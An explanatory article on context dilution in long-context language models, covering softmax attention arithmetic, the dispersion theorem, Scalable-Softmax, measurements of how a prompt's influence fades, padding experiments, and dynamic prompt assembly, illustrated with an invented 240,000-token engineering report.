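# Context dilution in long documents, and assembling the prompt afresh at each step

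## What happens when a language model is given a long document?

In context dilution, a passage influences a language model's output less as the text around it grows. A model may correctly answer a question about a paragraph when the prompt holds little else, but get it wrong when the same paragraph is inside a book, even though the model received the whole book. One response is dynamic prompt assembly, in which a program works through the document in steps and builds a new, short prompt for each step from selected parts. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) places this kind of assembly within context engineering, the wider field of methods for choosing and arranging the text that a model receives.

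In an invented example, an engineering firm has a report of 240,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), divided into 600 passages of 400 tokens each. The firm wants to check every passage for conflicts with the rest. Passage 112 gives the cost of a bridge as 4.2 million euros, but passage 530, which someone else wrote months later, gives it as 4.6 million. The 600 passages make 179,700 pairs, and someone has to compare these two passages to find the conflict.

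### Tokens, the window, and what survives between calls

A language model processes text as tokens, not as letters or words. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into fragments. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use a rate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, the firm's report is about 180,000 words long and each passage about 300. *Great Expectations*, at roughly 245,000 tokens, is almost exactly as long as the report.

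The context is all the text that a model takes in for one call: instructions, document text, the model's earlier outputs, and the results of any tools it has used. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in one call. Belcak and colleagues list windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and about a million for GPT 5.6 Sol. The report is too long for the first, barely fits the second, and fills about a quarter of the third. The window often has to hold the answer too. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, counts the response as part of the total. Under that rule, a 256,000-token window would leave 16,000 tokens for the instructions and everything the model writes.

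The model keeps nothing between calls. Training fixed its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and a call does not change them. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the program around it sends the start again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with each request. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation in Anthropic's service, outside the model, so developers don't have to resend it.

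The harness is the program that builds the prompts, runs the tools and stores the results. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write in *Context Compaction Theory* that it must construct the model's input on every call. Somebody therefore always decides what goes in, even if the decision is to paste in the whole report. Whatever the harness leaves out has no effect on that call.

### One attention step

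*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's vector to another's, so without it the figure in passage 112 could not affect anything the model computes at passage 530.

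It works like this. From every token's vector the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of each token in turn, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is a raw score for each token, high where query and key match in a way that training has made useful. *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the standard name for these raw scores, logits. (The same word also serves for the scores a model gives to possible next tokens at the very end of its computation, which are a separate matter.)

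A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its share is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens available to the current one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights, and they always sum to 1. The model multiplies each token's value vector by its share and adds up the results.

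*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens this to a memory with addresses, where the weights show which addresses match a request and the output averages what those addresses hold. Unlike computer memory, which returns one item for one address, softmax attention returns a blend. Every available token contributes to it, however irrelevant, because $e^{s}$ is never zero. Vaswani and colleagues had already noted that this averaging led to "reduced effective resolution". They tried to counteract it by running eight attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

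Language models that generate text also apply a causal mask. Before softmax, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the bridge example, the model cannot use passage 530 while processing passage 112, so it can only register the clash at passage 530 or later.

The model adds the blend to the token's old vector, an arrangement known as a residual connection. The token therefore keeps its earlier content, and a small attention share means a small addition to it. A further computation then works on each token separately. Attention and this computation together make up a layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers; current large models stack dozens. Stacking lets information pass between passages indirectly. A token in passage 400 can pick up the bridge's cost from passage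 112 in one layer, and a token in passage 530 can pick it up from passage 400 in the next. A low attention weight between two passages in one layer therefore suggests weak influence but doesn't prove it.

Causal masking also saves work. Text added at the end cannot change what the model has computed for earlier tokens, so the server can store their keys and values and reuse them. This store is the token cache, or KV cache in most of the literature. It does not give the model a memory, since the earlier text must still be part of the context. The saving is incomplete because each new token's query must still be compared with every stored key. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three models with public weights, generating a token took 3.6 to 7 times as much work with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

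The description above applies to layers with full attention, and all the models that Belcak and colleagues describe have some. Other layers have a shorter range. In Gemma 4 31B, for instance, some layers reach back only 1,024 tokens, or about two and a half passages of the firm's report, and the layers between them handle longer distances.

### Four ways it can go wrong

Suppose the firm puts the whole report into one prompt and the model misses the bridge. Four quite different things may have happened.

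A model may miss part of a long document because that part never reached it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, sent a codebase of about 63,000 tokens to a model on a laptop and got a disappointing answer that seemed to describe only the last file. The usage count showed only 2,048 input tokens, because Ollama, the program hosting the model, had a default limit of that size and had passed on about a thirtieth of the prompt. The same setting would let through about five of the 600 passages in the firm's report. Counting input tokens exposes this kind of accidental cut-off, which has nothing to do with attention. Text can also be removed on purpose. Chat applications can drop the oldest text as new text comes in, and in compaction, the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary and continues from that. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that whatever compaction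 discards no longer reaches the model in later steps.

In dilution, the model receives the whole passage, but the passage has less effect on the answer. Attention shares sum to 1, so every added token takes some of the total, even one with a low score. *The Laws of Context Allocation (2026)* measured how much each document contributed to the answer in prompts of at most 5,485 tokens. Each document's contribution shrank as the number of documents grew, with an elasticity of −0.68, so doubling the number cut each contribution by a little under 40 percent. Cut-off cannot explain this, because the prompts were far shorter than any current window. It is less clear how much of the decline is due to attention. The slope varied with how many of the documents contained the same answer, and documents that repeat one another would split the credit under any mechanism.

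Distraction comes from distractors, which are passages that resemble the relevant one but don't answer the question. If the report also gives the costs of nine other bridges, their keys may match the query for this bridge's cost nearly as well as the right key does, and a few high scores can take as much of the total attention as thousands of low ones. Checking for conflicts is awkward because two passages that contradict each other usually look alike. Their similarity helps the model find them, but other passages that share it can mislead the model.

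Position is the last of the four. Moving passage 112 to the front of the report may change the model's chance of using it, even if every other word stays the same. This position bias has historically favoured the start and end of the context over the middle.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) arrive at nearly the same division from theory in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They connect long-context failure to softmax dilution, "score aliasing" and "positional aliasing". Their list omits cut-off, which is reasonable because their subject is text that has already reached the model. In June 2025 Willison passed on a different division by the writer Drew Breunig, whose four headings are poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash. Breunig sorts mostly by what is wrong with the content. He uses "distraction" to mean that a model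 relies so heavily on a long context that it neglects what it learned in training, which is not how the word is used here.

### What the names mean

"Context dilution" has no single agreed definition. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *HyMem*, treat it as a property of the text. They study agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, and calculate the share of the context that is relevant to planning. When logs and tool results pile up and that share falls, they call it context dilution, whether or not the output gets worse. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) uses a related term, "score dilution", for a problem inside the model, the collapse of attention on the target as the context grows. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, treat "lost in the middle", "context rot" and "context dilution" as three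 names for one phenomenon. That is convenient in a guide for social scientists, but it merges an effect of position with an effect of quantity.

The opening sentence defines dilution as a fall in a passage's influence on what the model produces. Falling attention weights are therefore a possible cause of dilution, and a falling share of useful text is one circumstance that may bring it about. Dilution in this sense doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, attention to the relevant statement could fall to about half its level in a short prompt before performance suffered much. Beyond that point, the model failed abruptly.

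"Context rot" is the broader term. On 18 June 2025 Willison quoted a comment from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in which a user called Workaccount2 complained that models "poison their own context" and proposed the phrase. The complaint was mainly about long sessions full of distractions and dead ends, though the user added that with Google's Gemini 2.5 the rot started to show at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. To get around this, the user had the session summarised and started a new one from the summary, which is compaction by hand. A month later Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, used the phrase in a report on 18 models whose performance grew less reliable as their inputs grew. Liu, among others, credits that report with the name. The term has since broadened to mean the measured fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows, whatever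 the cause, so it can include dilution, distraction and position bias at once.

### Two ways to process the report

The firm can send all 240,000 tokens in one prompt and ask for a list of conflicts. If the window is large enough, every passage is in the context and the model can compare any two. But passage 112 is only one of 600 passages, including some about bridges, so it may have little influence on the answer.

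The harness can instead make 600 calls, one per passage, each with a new prompt of perhaps a few thousand tokens. The prompt contains the current passage, its neighbours, a handful of distant passages that seem related, and short records of what the model found at earlier steps. Each passage then has far less text around it, but the harness now deliberately leaves most of the document out of every prompt. If it does not select passage 112 for the step on passage 530, and no earlier record mentions the 4.2 million, the model cannot find the conflict at that step, however well it handles what it was sent.

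## Why does each passage carry less weight as the context grows?

The weight a token loses in a single attention head as the context grows is easy to calculate, but the effect on the model's output is harder to determine because a passage can influence the output by more than one route.

### One relevant token among many

Suppose the model has taken in $n$ tokens and only one of them matters at the current step, the "4.2" in passage 112. Let its raw score be $s + m$, while each of the other $n - 1$ tokens scores $s$. The gap $m$ is the logit margin. Softmax gives the relevant token a share of

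$$a = \frac{e^{s+m}}{e^{s+m} + (n-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1}$$

The score $s$ cancels out, so the token's share of attention depends only on the margin and the number of tokens. With a margin of 5, the token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary one. That gives it about 13 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, and about 0.15 percent among 100,000.

| Tokens in the context | Share at a margin of 5 | Margin needed for half the weight |
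|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 (a short assembled prompt) | 3.6% | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |
| 240,000 (the firm's whole report) | 0.06% | 12.4 |

The last column sets the share to one half, so $e^m$ must equal $n - 1$ and the margin must be $\ln(n-1)$. Doubling the context adds only 0.69 to the required margin, and going from a 4,000-token prompt to the whole report adds about 4.1. But the softmax formula doesn't supply that extra margin. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* proves more generally that guaranteeing the target a fixed share against the worst possible distractors requires a margin that grows with the logarithm of the context length. This is difficult for a model whose weights no longer change. According to the same paper, longer reasoning doesn't easily solve the problem, because the tokens a model writes while thinking can't add much to the margin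 unless one of them has already put substantial attention on the target.

Real scores aren't all equal, and the exponential magnifies the differences. A token whose score is 1 below the target's takes $e^4 \approx 55$ times as much weight as one whose score is 5 below. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extend the formula to a mixture of ordinary filler and "hard" distractors that resemble the target. In a large context, if a fraction $p$ of the filler gives way to hard distractors, the target's share is multiplied by

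$$\frac{1}{1 + p\,(e^{g} - 1)}$$

where $g$ is how much higher the hard distractors score than the filler. With $g = 4$, replacing just a tenth of the filler cuts the target's share by 84 percent without adding a single token. In the firm's report, the nine other bridges could do this kind of damage.

Several relevant tokens together receive more attention than one, but *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) proves that the total attention on a fixed set of relevant tokens shrinks as the rest of the text grows, even if those tokens match the query better on average than the others do. The model's prediction becomes less and less sensitive to what they contain. The paper allows an exception for models with a causal mask when the relevant tokens fall in a special range of positions.

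A passage can lose attention weight and still have the highest score. Ghaffari and colleagues base their theorem on the case where it loses first place. As candidates multiply, the highest score among the irrelevant ones tends to rise, until one of them overtakes the target. They treat the growing softmax denominator as a separate, cumulative cause of failure. Liu summarises their condition for staying ahead as a margin that grows with $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of distractors. This is slower than the $\log N$ growth needed to keep a fixed share of the attention. So the "4.2" could have the highest score in all 240,000 tokens and still receive very little attention.

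### The dispersion theorem

The arithmetic so far leaves a way out, since a model could in principle produce larger margins in longer contexts. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that it can't do so indefinitely. If all the scores lie within a fixed range of width $\delta$, then every token's share lies between

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

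Both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so a token's share of attention must approach zero as the context grows, however well it matches. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

The theorem then shows that a transformer's scores do have a fixed range. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite set. Each layer applies continuous functions and weighted averages, which can't turn a bounded set of vectors into an unbounded one. Queries, keys and their products therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the input. The result applies to every softmax head that can attend to the whole context.

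To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, but only 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. Their images of the attention weights show a sharp peak flattening towards uniform as the sets grow. Sharpening the softmax whenever attention looked too diffuse raised accuracy to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items and 14.0 percent at 16,384. They call this fix ad hoc because the theorem still applies to it.

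The theorem gives the limit that attention approaches as the context grows, and $\delta$ determines how long the context must be to get close to it. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two of Google's Gemma models while the models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. With $\delta$ at 5.7, no token in a 240,000-token context could receive more than about 0.12 percent of a head's attention. The margin of 5 in the table is thus realistic for an average head, and perhaps generous, because $\delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and most tokens score somewhere in between.

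### Scaling the scores with length

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, attacks the problem at the formula. Scalable-Softmax multiplies every raw score by $s \log n$ before softmax, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is now a scaling constant that each head learns in training. (The logarithm is the natural one.) The relevant token's share becomes

$$\frac{e^{(s \ln n)\,m}}{e^{(s \ln n)\,m} + n - 1} = \frac{n^{sm}}{n^{sm} + n - 1}$$

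Now the token's weight and the combined weight of the others both scale as powers of $n$. As the context grows, the token's share tends to 1 if $sm$ is greater than 1 and to 0 if $sm$ is less than 1. A head can therefore stay focused at any length once the margin exceeds about $1/s$, and it can still spread its attention when no token has a margin that large. In Nakanishi's example, with a margin of 5 and $s = 0.43$, the share is above 99.9 percent at both 1,000 and 100,000 tokens.

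That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the multiplier is already about 3 at 1,000 tokens, and tripling the scores would make any softmax look sharp. A smaller constant isolates the effect of length better. Nakanishi used a starting value of $s = 0.168$ when adding Scalable-Softmax to a model that had already finished training, which keeps the average multiplier at about 1 over the lengths seen in training. With that value, a margin of 5 gives a share of 25 percent at 1,000 tokens and 14 percent at 100,000. With ordinary softmax, the share falls from 13 percent to 0.15 percent over the same range.

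Nakanishi got the logarithm from an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start could find a seven-digit number in contexts about ten times longer than any they had trained on, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax during or after training improved, but remained well behind those that had used it from the start.

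These models are very small, and all the long-context tests also changed a setting of the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents token positions. The standard model performed poorly with that change even at short lengths, so some of its deficit is not due to dispersion. Scaling also enlarges every gap between scores, including the lead of a wrong token that happens to score highest. Ghaffari and colleagues likewise note that sharpening in general makes attention more sensitive to noise in the scores.

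*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers Scalable-Softmax for retrieval from document collections approaching a million tokens. It compares this with a cruder method that scores whole documents first and includes only a shortlist in the softmax. The shortlist makes $n$ smaller, so the margin has to outweigh fewer competing terms. Dynamic prompt assembly also reduces $n$, but does so outside the model.

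### How a trained head can stay sharp

The averages for Gemma hide large differences between heads. The widest spread in the 2-billion-parameter model was 14.8. A head with that spread could give one token up to 92 percent of its attention in a 240,000-token context, if every other token had the lowest possible score. In the 7-billion model the widest spread was 32.7, and the theorem's upper limit on one token's share of attention falls below 100 percent only beyond about 160 trillion tokens. Dispersion is inevitable as the context grows without bound, but for some heads the theorem guarantees it only at lengths far beyond any context window.

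Training can produce such heads because large weights yield large scores. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared the open model Pythia-160m before and after training. Before training, a token's scores for the preceding text typically had a spread of about 2. Afterwards, the typical spread was 17 to 18 in the first three layers, and in the deep layers it was too large for the computer's number format to represent. However, a wide spread doesn't guarantee that the highest score goes to anything useful, since trained heads often score the first token of the text highest.

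Behavioural evidence also supports this. Liu surrounded a stated fact with neutral filler, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters still retrieved the fact almost perfectly at 32,000 tokens. Some attention heads must have kept a usable share of their attention on it. In short-range layers like those of Gemma 4 31B, the number of competing tokens stops growing.

### How fast a prompt's influence fades

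Xiang measures the trace that a prompt leaves in the model's internal vectors, which is closer to the model's output than attention shares are. Xiang puts the same human-written continuation after two prompts, which may differ by a single word or be entirely unrelated, and compares the vectors at the same point in the two runs. Because the continuation is identical, any difference must come from the prompt.

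Information from the prompt can reach a later token by a direct path, where the token attends to the prompt, or by a relay path, where it attends to a continuation token that already contains information from the prompt. Only the direct path exists in the first layer, because the continuation tokens are still the same in both runs.

Xiang proved that the difference after $t$ tokens is at most of the order

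$$O\!\left(\frac{P\,(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}\right)$$

where $P$ is the length of the prompt and $L$ the number of layers. The direct path explains the factor $P/t$: a fixed number of prompt tokens competes with a growing number of others. For the logarithms, suppose that the continuation token at distance $j$ carries a trace of size $P/j$. A token in the next layer that averages over all of them receives

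$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{j} \approx \frac{P \ln t}{t}$$

Each further layer can repeat this and add at most one more logarithm. Relay therefore slows the fading but can't stop it in the long run. The proof requires scores with a fixed range, so it doesn't cover Scalable-Softmax. It also doesn't cover layers that see only a limited stretch of text.

For trained models, the bound is informative only when $t$ is far larger than $P e^{\delta}$, which is beyond any length Xiang could test. With the spreads in trained Pythia-160m and a prompt of 26 tokens, $t$ would have to be well over half a billion tokens, and the measurements stop at about 2,000. So the measured rates have to be judged separately from the theorem.

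Xiang summarises those rates with an exponent $\alpha$: the difference shrinks with distance $t$ roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$. If attention were spread evenly and only the direct path mattered, $\alpha$ would be 1, and doubling the distance would halve the difference. Beyond their first layers, trained models mostly have exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, doubling the distance leaves 66 percent of the difference, and a tenfold increase leaves 25 percent. The first layer of trained Pythia-160m, which has no relay, has an exponent of 0.97, very close to the value of 1 for pure dilution.

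Untrained copies of the same models forget more slowly, with exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Relay explains why. In untrained Pythia-160m, it hardly fades and accounts for 73 to 97 percent of the late difference in the layers after the first. Training weakens relay within roughly the first billion tokens. In the fully trained model, the two paths partly cancel, so Xiang trusts only their sum.

The size of the initial difference doesn't seem to affect how fast it fades. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded with an exponent of 0.70, and the difference from a one-word change with 0.69. The difference between paraphrases faded more slowly, at 0.59.

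Xiang's exponents give only a weak estimate of how much of passage 112 remains by passage 530, which mentions the same bridge. The passages are about 167,000 tokens apart, and an exponent of 0.6 would leave under 3 percent of the trace that remained after 400 tokens. However, the largest models in the study have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the trained Qwen models, the fading slowed towards the end of the measured range, so the curve may not continue in the same way. More importantly, the study's continuations had nothing to do with the prompts, so the exponents describe what remains of a passage when the later text is unrelated to it. Because passage 530 mentions the same bridge, its queries should match passage 112 far better than those of a random encyclopedia text would.

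### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang also tested the cause by raising the prompt tokens' raw scores to offset the fall in their share that evenly spread attention would produce. Adding $\ln(\text{context length} ÷ \text{prompt length})$ to each score multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by that ratio. In untrained Pythia-160m, this almost stopped the fading, with exponents falling to 0.10 or less. In the trained model, they fell from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29, depending on the layer. Tuning the boost separately for each head made the prompt's trace grow slightly with distance.

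A boost this strong might simply break the model, so Xiang ran a placebo that gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. In the last measured layer, the placebo lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.53, while boosting the prompt lowered it to 0.25. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 10 percent with the placebo, 16 percent with the prompt boost, and at least 140 percent with the tuned version.

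Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. The experiment better supports a slightly weaker claim, that the prompt fades because later tokens attend to it less. A growing boost would offset any decline in attention to the prompt, including one caused by a learned preference for recent text.

The effect also appears in what models write. Xiang told a small Qwen chat model to answer only in French and let it generate 2,048 tokens. 31 percent of its answers stayed fully in French, and a half-strength boost to its attention to the instruction raised that to 94 percent. On a larger model, a constant boost worked just as well as one with the same average strength that grew with length, so the extra attention evidently helped whether or not it grew. Boosted models also tended to start writing about the instruction itself.

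### Leaving out one document at a time

*The Laws of Context Allocation* measures influence on the output by deleting documents. A model first writes an answer $y$ to a question from a set of documents $C$. The researchers then remove one document $d$ and calculate how much less probable the model now finds the same answer:

$$\text{influence}(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid C) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus \{d\})\Big]$$

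Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the question stays in the prompt throughout. Nothing has to be written again, so each document requires only one pass through the model.

The researchers tested the probe on sets of documents in which they knew which two held the needed answers. When the padding documents were on the same topic but held no answer, the probe still ranked a needed document above a padding one 88 percent of the time with three documents and 82 percent with 24. Keyword matching did no better than chance with three documents.

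The paper's elasticity of −0.68 describes the share of documents whose contribution is large enough to count as used, not the size of each document's contribution. Doubling the number of documents reduces that share to about 62 percent of its earlier value, since $2^{-0.68} \approx 0.62$. A model that used four documents out of eight would use about five out of sixteen, so any given document is less likely to be used, even though the total number used rises slightly.

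The paper treats this as proof that longer contexts dilute each passage's contribution. This is plausible, but at least three other factors move the number in the same direction.

The probe's scoring rescales the contributions so that they sum to 1, and the −0.68 comes from a threshold that stays the same as documents are added. If that threshold applies to the rescaled values, as the description suggests, then at most ten documents can reach a 10 percent threshold, whether the prompt holds twelve or a hundred. The result clearly depends heavily on the choice of measure. When the researchers compared deleting a document with replacing it with neutral text of the same length, they reported elasticities of only −0.104 and −0.112.

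Redundancy is another reason. If two documents both give the answer, the model can lose either one and still have the other, so the probe scores both near zero. Larger sets contain more such pairs. The researchers sorted 2,880 observations by how much the documents repeated each other. Where no answer-bearing passage had a duplicate, the share in use fell from 56 percent with two documents to 20 percent with 24, an elasticity of −0.43. With heavy duplication, the elasticity was −0.67. Each doubling of the number of documents therefore leaves 74 percent of the share in the first case and 63 percent in the second. Duplicates can thus account for roughly a third of the steepest decline (−0.68), and the rest needs some other explanation. This comparison is rough because the model wrote a new answer for each set size in these observations.

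The documents added to a longer context are also worse, because a search engine puts its best results first. For one set of ambiguous factual questions, 47 percent of the top five documents contained a correct answer, against 21 percent of those ranked 11 to 30. A model may therefore be right to ignore most of the lower-ranked documents.

The −0.68 figure therefore looks more like an upper bound on dilution than an estimate of it, at least for the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models and short prompts in the study. The same difficulty would arise with the firm's report if its executive summary repeated the bridge's cost from passage 112. Deleting passage 112 might then change nothing, even if the model had relied on it.

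### Why attention weights are a poor measure of influence

It would be much simpler to read the influence of a passage off the attention weights. Several things get in the way.

Much of the weight goes to tokens that carry no relevant meaning. Softmax makes every head distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the context is useful, and trained models tend to put the surplus on the first few tokens, called attention sinks. *FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on training models for long contexts, found that after standard fine-tuning only 13.5 percent of attention went to the content of the context. A prompt can therefore receive a lot of attention because its first token is a sink. In Xiang's comparison, a sink shared by both prompts cancels out because it contributes the same thing to both runs.

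An attention weight also doesn't measure the value vector it multiplies, so a large weight on an uninformative vector may change the output less than a small weight on an informative one. Nor does a token's weight on the original passage include information relayed through other tokens. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, attention to the prompt missed the relay, and afterward the attention sinks dominated.

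Averaging attention over all heads makes it a worse predictor of performance, because most heads have nothing to do with the task. Liu obtained much better predictions by picking, for each model, the eight heads that attended most to the relevant statement in a short prompt, then measuring the same heads in longer prompts. Across 126,473 trials on five models, their attention to the statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance fell, while context length explained 2 to 8 percent.

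So weights can be informative when one knows where to look, but the same heads explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation when the context held no statement that contradicted the relevant one, partly because there was little loss to explain. Liu also didn't test whether altering the attention changed performance, and the models in that analysis had at most 3 billion parameters.

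## Is the harm done by length itself or by distracting text?

Adding text to a prompt makes it longer, may move the relevant passage farther from the question, and may introduce text that resembles that passage. Several experiments vary one of these factors while holding another constant. Their conclusions differ, partly because they use different definitions of "length".

### Padding that carries no information

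Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length itself does harm. They split short problems into the evidence, meaning the information the model needs, and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. The problems were school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), small programming tasks (HumanEval) and an invented task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. The researchers kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models tend to find text most easily.

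To check that a model could still find the evidence, the researchers asked it to copy out the evidence and the question exactly in a separate run. Any difference counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97 percent of the exam questions perfectly, both in short prompts and after 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63 to 39 percent.

That is the clearest case, and "perfect retrieval" is a poor description of some of the others. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the exam questions fell by 20 points at 30,000 tokens, but its copying score fell by 29. That length is also close to the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. Copying and problem-solving were tested in separate runs, so a model that copied the evidence when told to may still have failed to use it when solving the problem.

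Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace. In another version, they moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence at the same distance from the question. The table gives the percentage points lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces in front | Masked padding between |
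|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 96 | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| Llama, maths | 88 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Llama, programming | 57 | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Mistral, adding variables | 68 | 66 | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| Mistral, maths | 71 | 34 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral, programming | 35 | 35 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
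| Average loss | | 41 | 24 | 14 | 26 |

Each experiment ran only once, and one baseline changed by about six points between versions, so small differences in the table mean little. It is still clear that essays do the most damage and that a good part of the loss remains when the padding has no content.

One example in the paper illustrates such a failure. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, so it had evidently found the evidence. A few lines later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and gave up.

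Larger commercial models generally did much better. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths, 3 on programming, 1 on the exam questions and nothing on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths and lost no more than 4 on anything else. Claude lost 6 points on maths but 68 on the exam questions, which left it below 15 percent. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so refusals or badly formatted answers probably caused much of that drop. The Claude figures also need some caution because the paper refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text but Claude 3.5 in its table, and the rows for programming and adding variables are identical, so one of them is presumably a copying error.

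### Is blank or masked padding really neutral?

Liu found that whitespace, which seems like the least distracting padding possible, can lower accuracy more than words do. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1 percent of a set of exam questions correctly without padding, 57.5 percent when neutral text filled the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0 percent when whitespace did. One possible reason is that the model saw very few runs of thousands of spaces in training. This is one small model, and the same may not hold for the two that Du and colleagues used, but the result makes it hard to treat the whitespace columns as measuring the effect of length alone.

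Masking has a similar problem. The same small model almost always found a fact in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but when Liu masked the filler and kept every position the same, accuracy fell to about half. If irrelevant text were the problem, hiding it should have helped. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking leaves between positions, which don't occur in training. Liu also repeated the masked exam-question test on Qwen2.5-7B and found losses of 11 to 18 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens. The effect is therefore real, but the gaps may be causing it.

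Wu, Du and Peng (2026) describe how a gap could do harm in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Du and Peng also worked on the padding study.) Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, with each pair turning at its own speed. In a typical Llama 3 set-up, over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs therefore add something close to random noise to the attention score as the distance changes. At some distances, this noise can reverse the ranking of two tokens, so that a query about a country scores "chair" above "France".

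Wu and colleagues tested 49 task settings and found that such reversals were the main problem in reasoning tasks. Adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without retraining, raised accuracy by as much as 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B. Those are the best cases, but they suggest that a fair amount of the damage attributed to length comes from how a model encodes distance.

With RoPE, attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens but not on their absolute positions, so masked padding can do harm only by widening the gap between the evidence and the question. Putting spaces before both doesn't widen that gap, and the average loss is then 14 points instead of 24, but the model still has to process the spaces. The padding study didn't test ordinary, harmless text in front with the evidence next to the question, which would come closest to testing length by itself.

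### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy with two calls. In the first, the model copies out the relevant parts of the long input. In the second, the prompt contains only the copied text and the question. This is a very small version of dynamic prompt assembly in which the model chooses the passages.

On maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without padding, so a little of the gain is unrelated to length.

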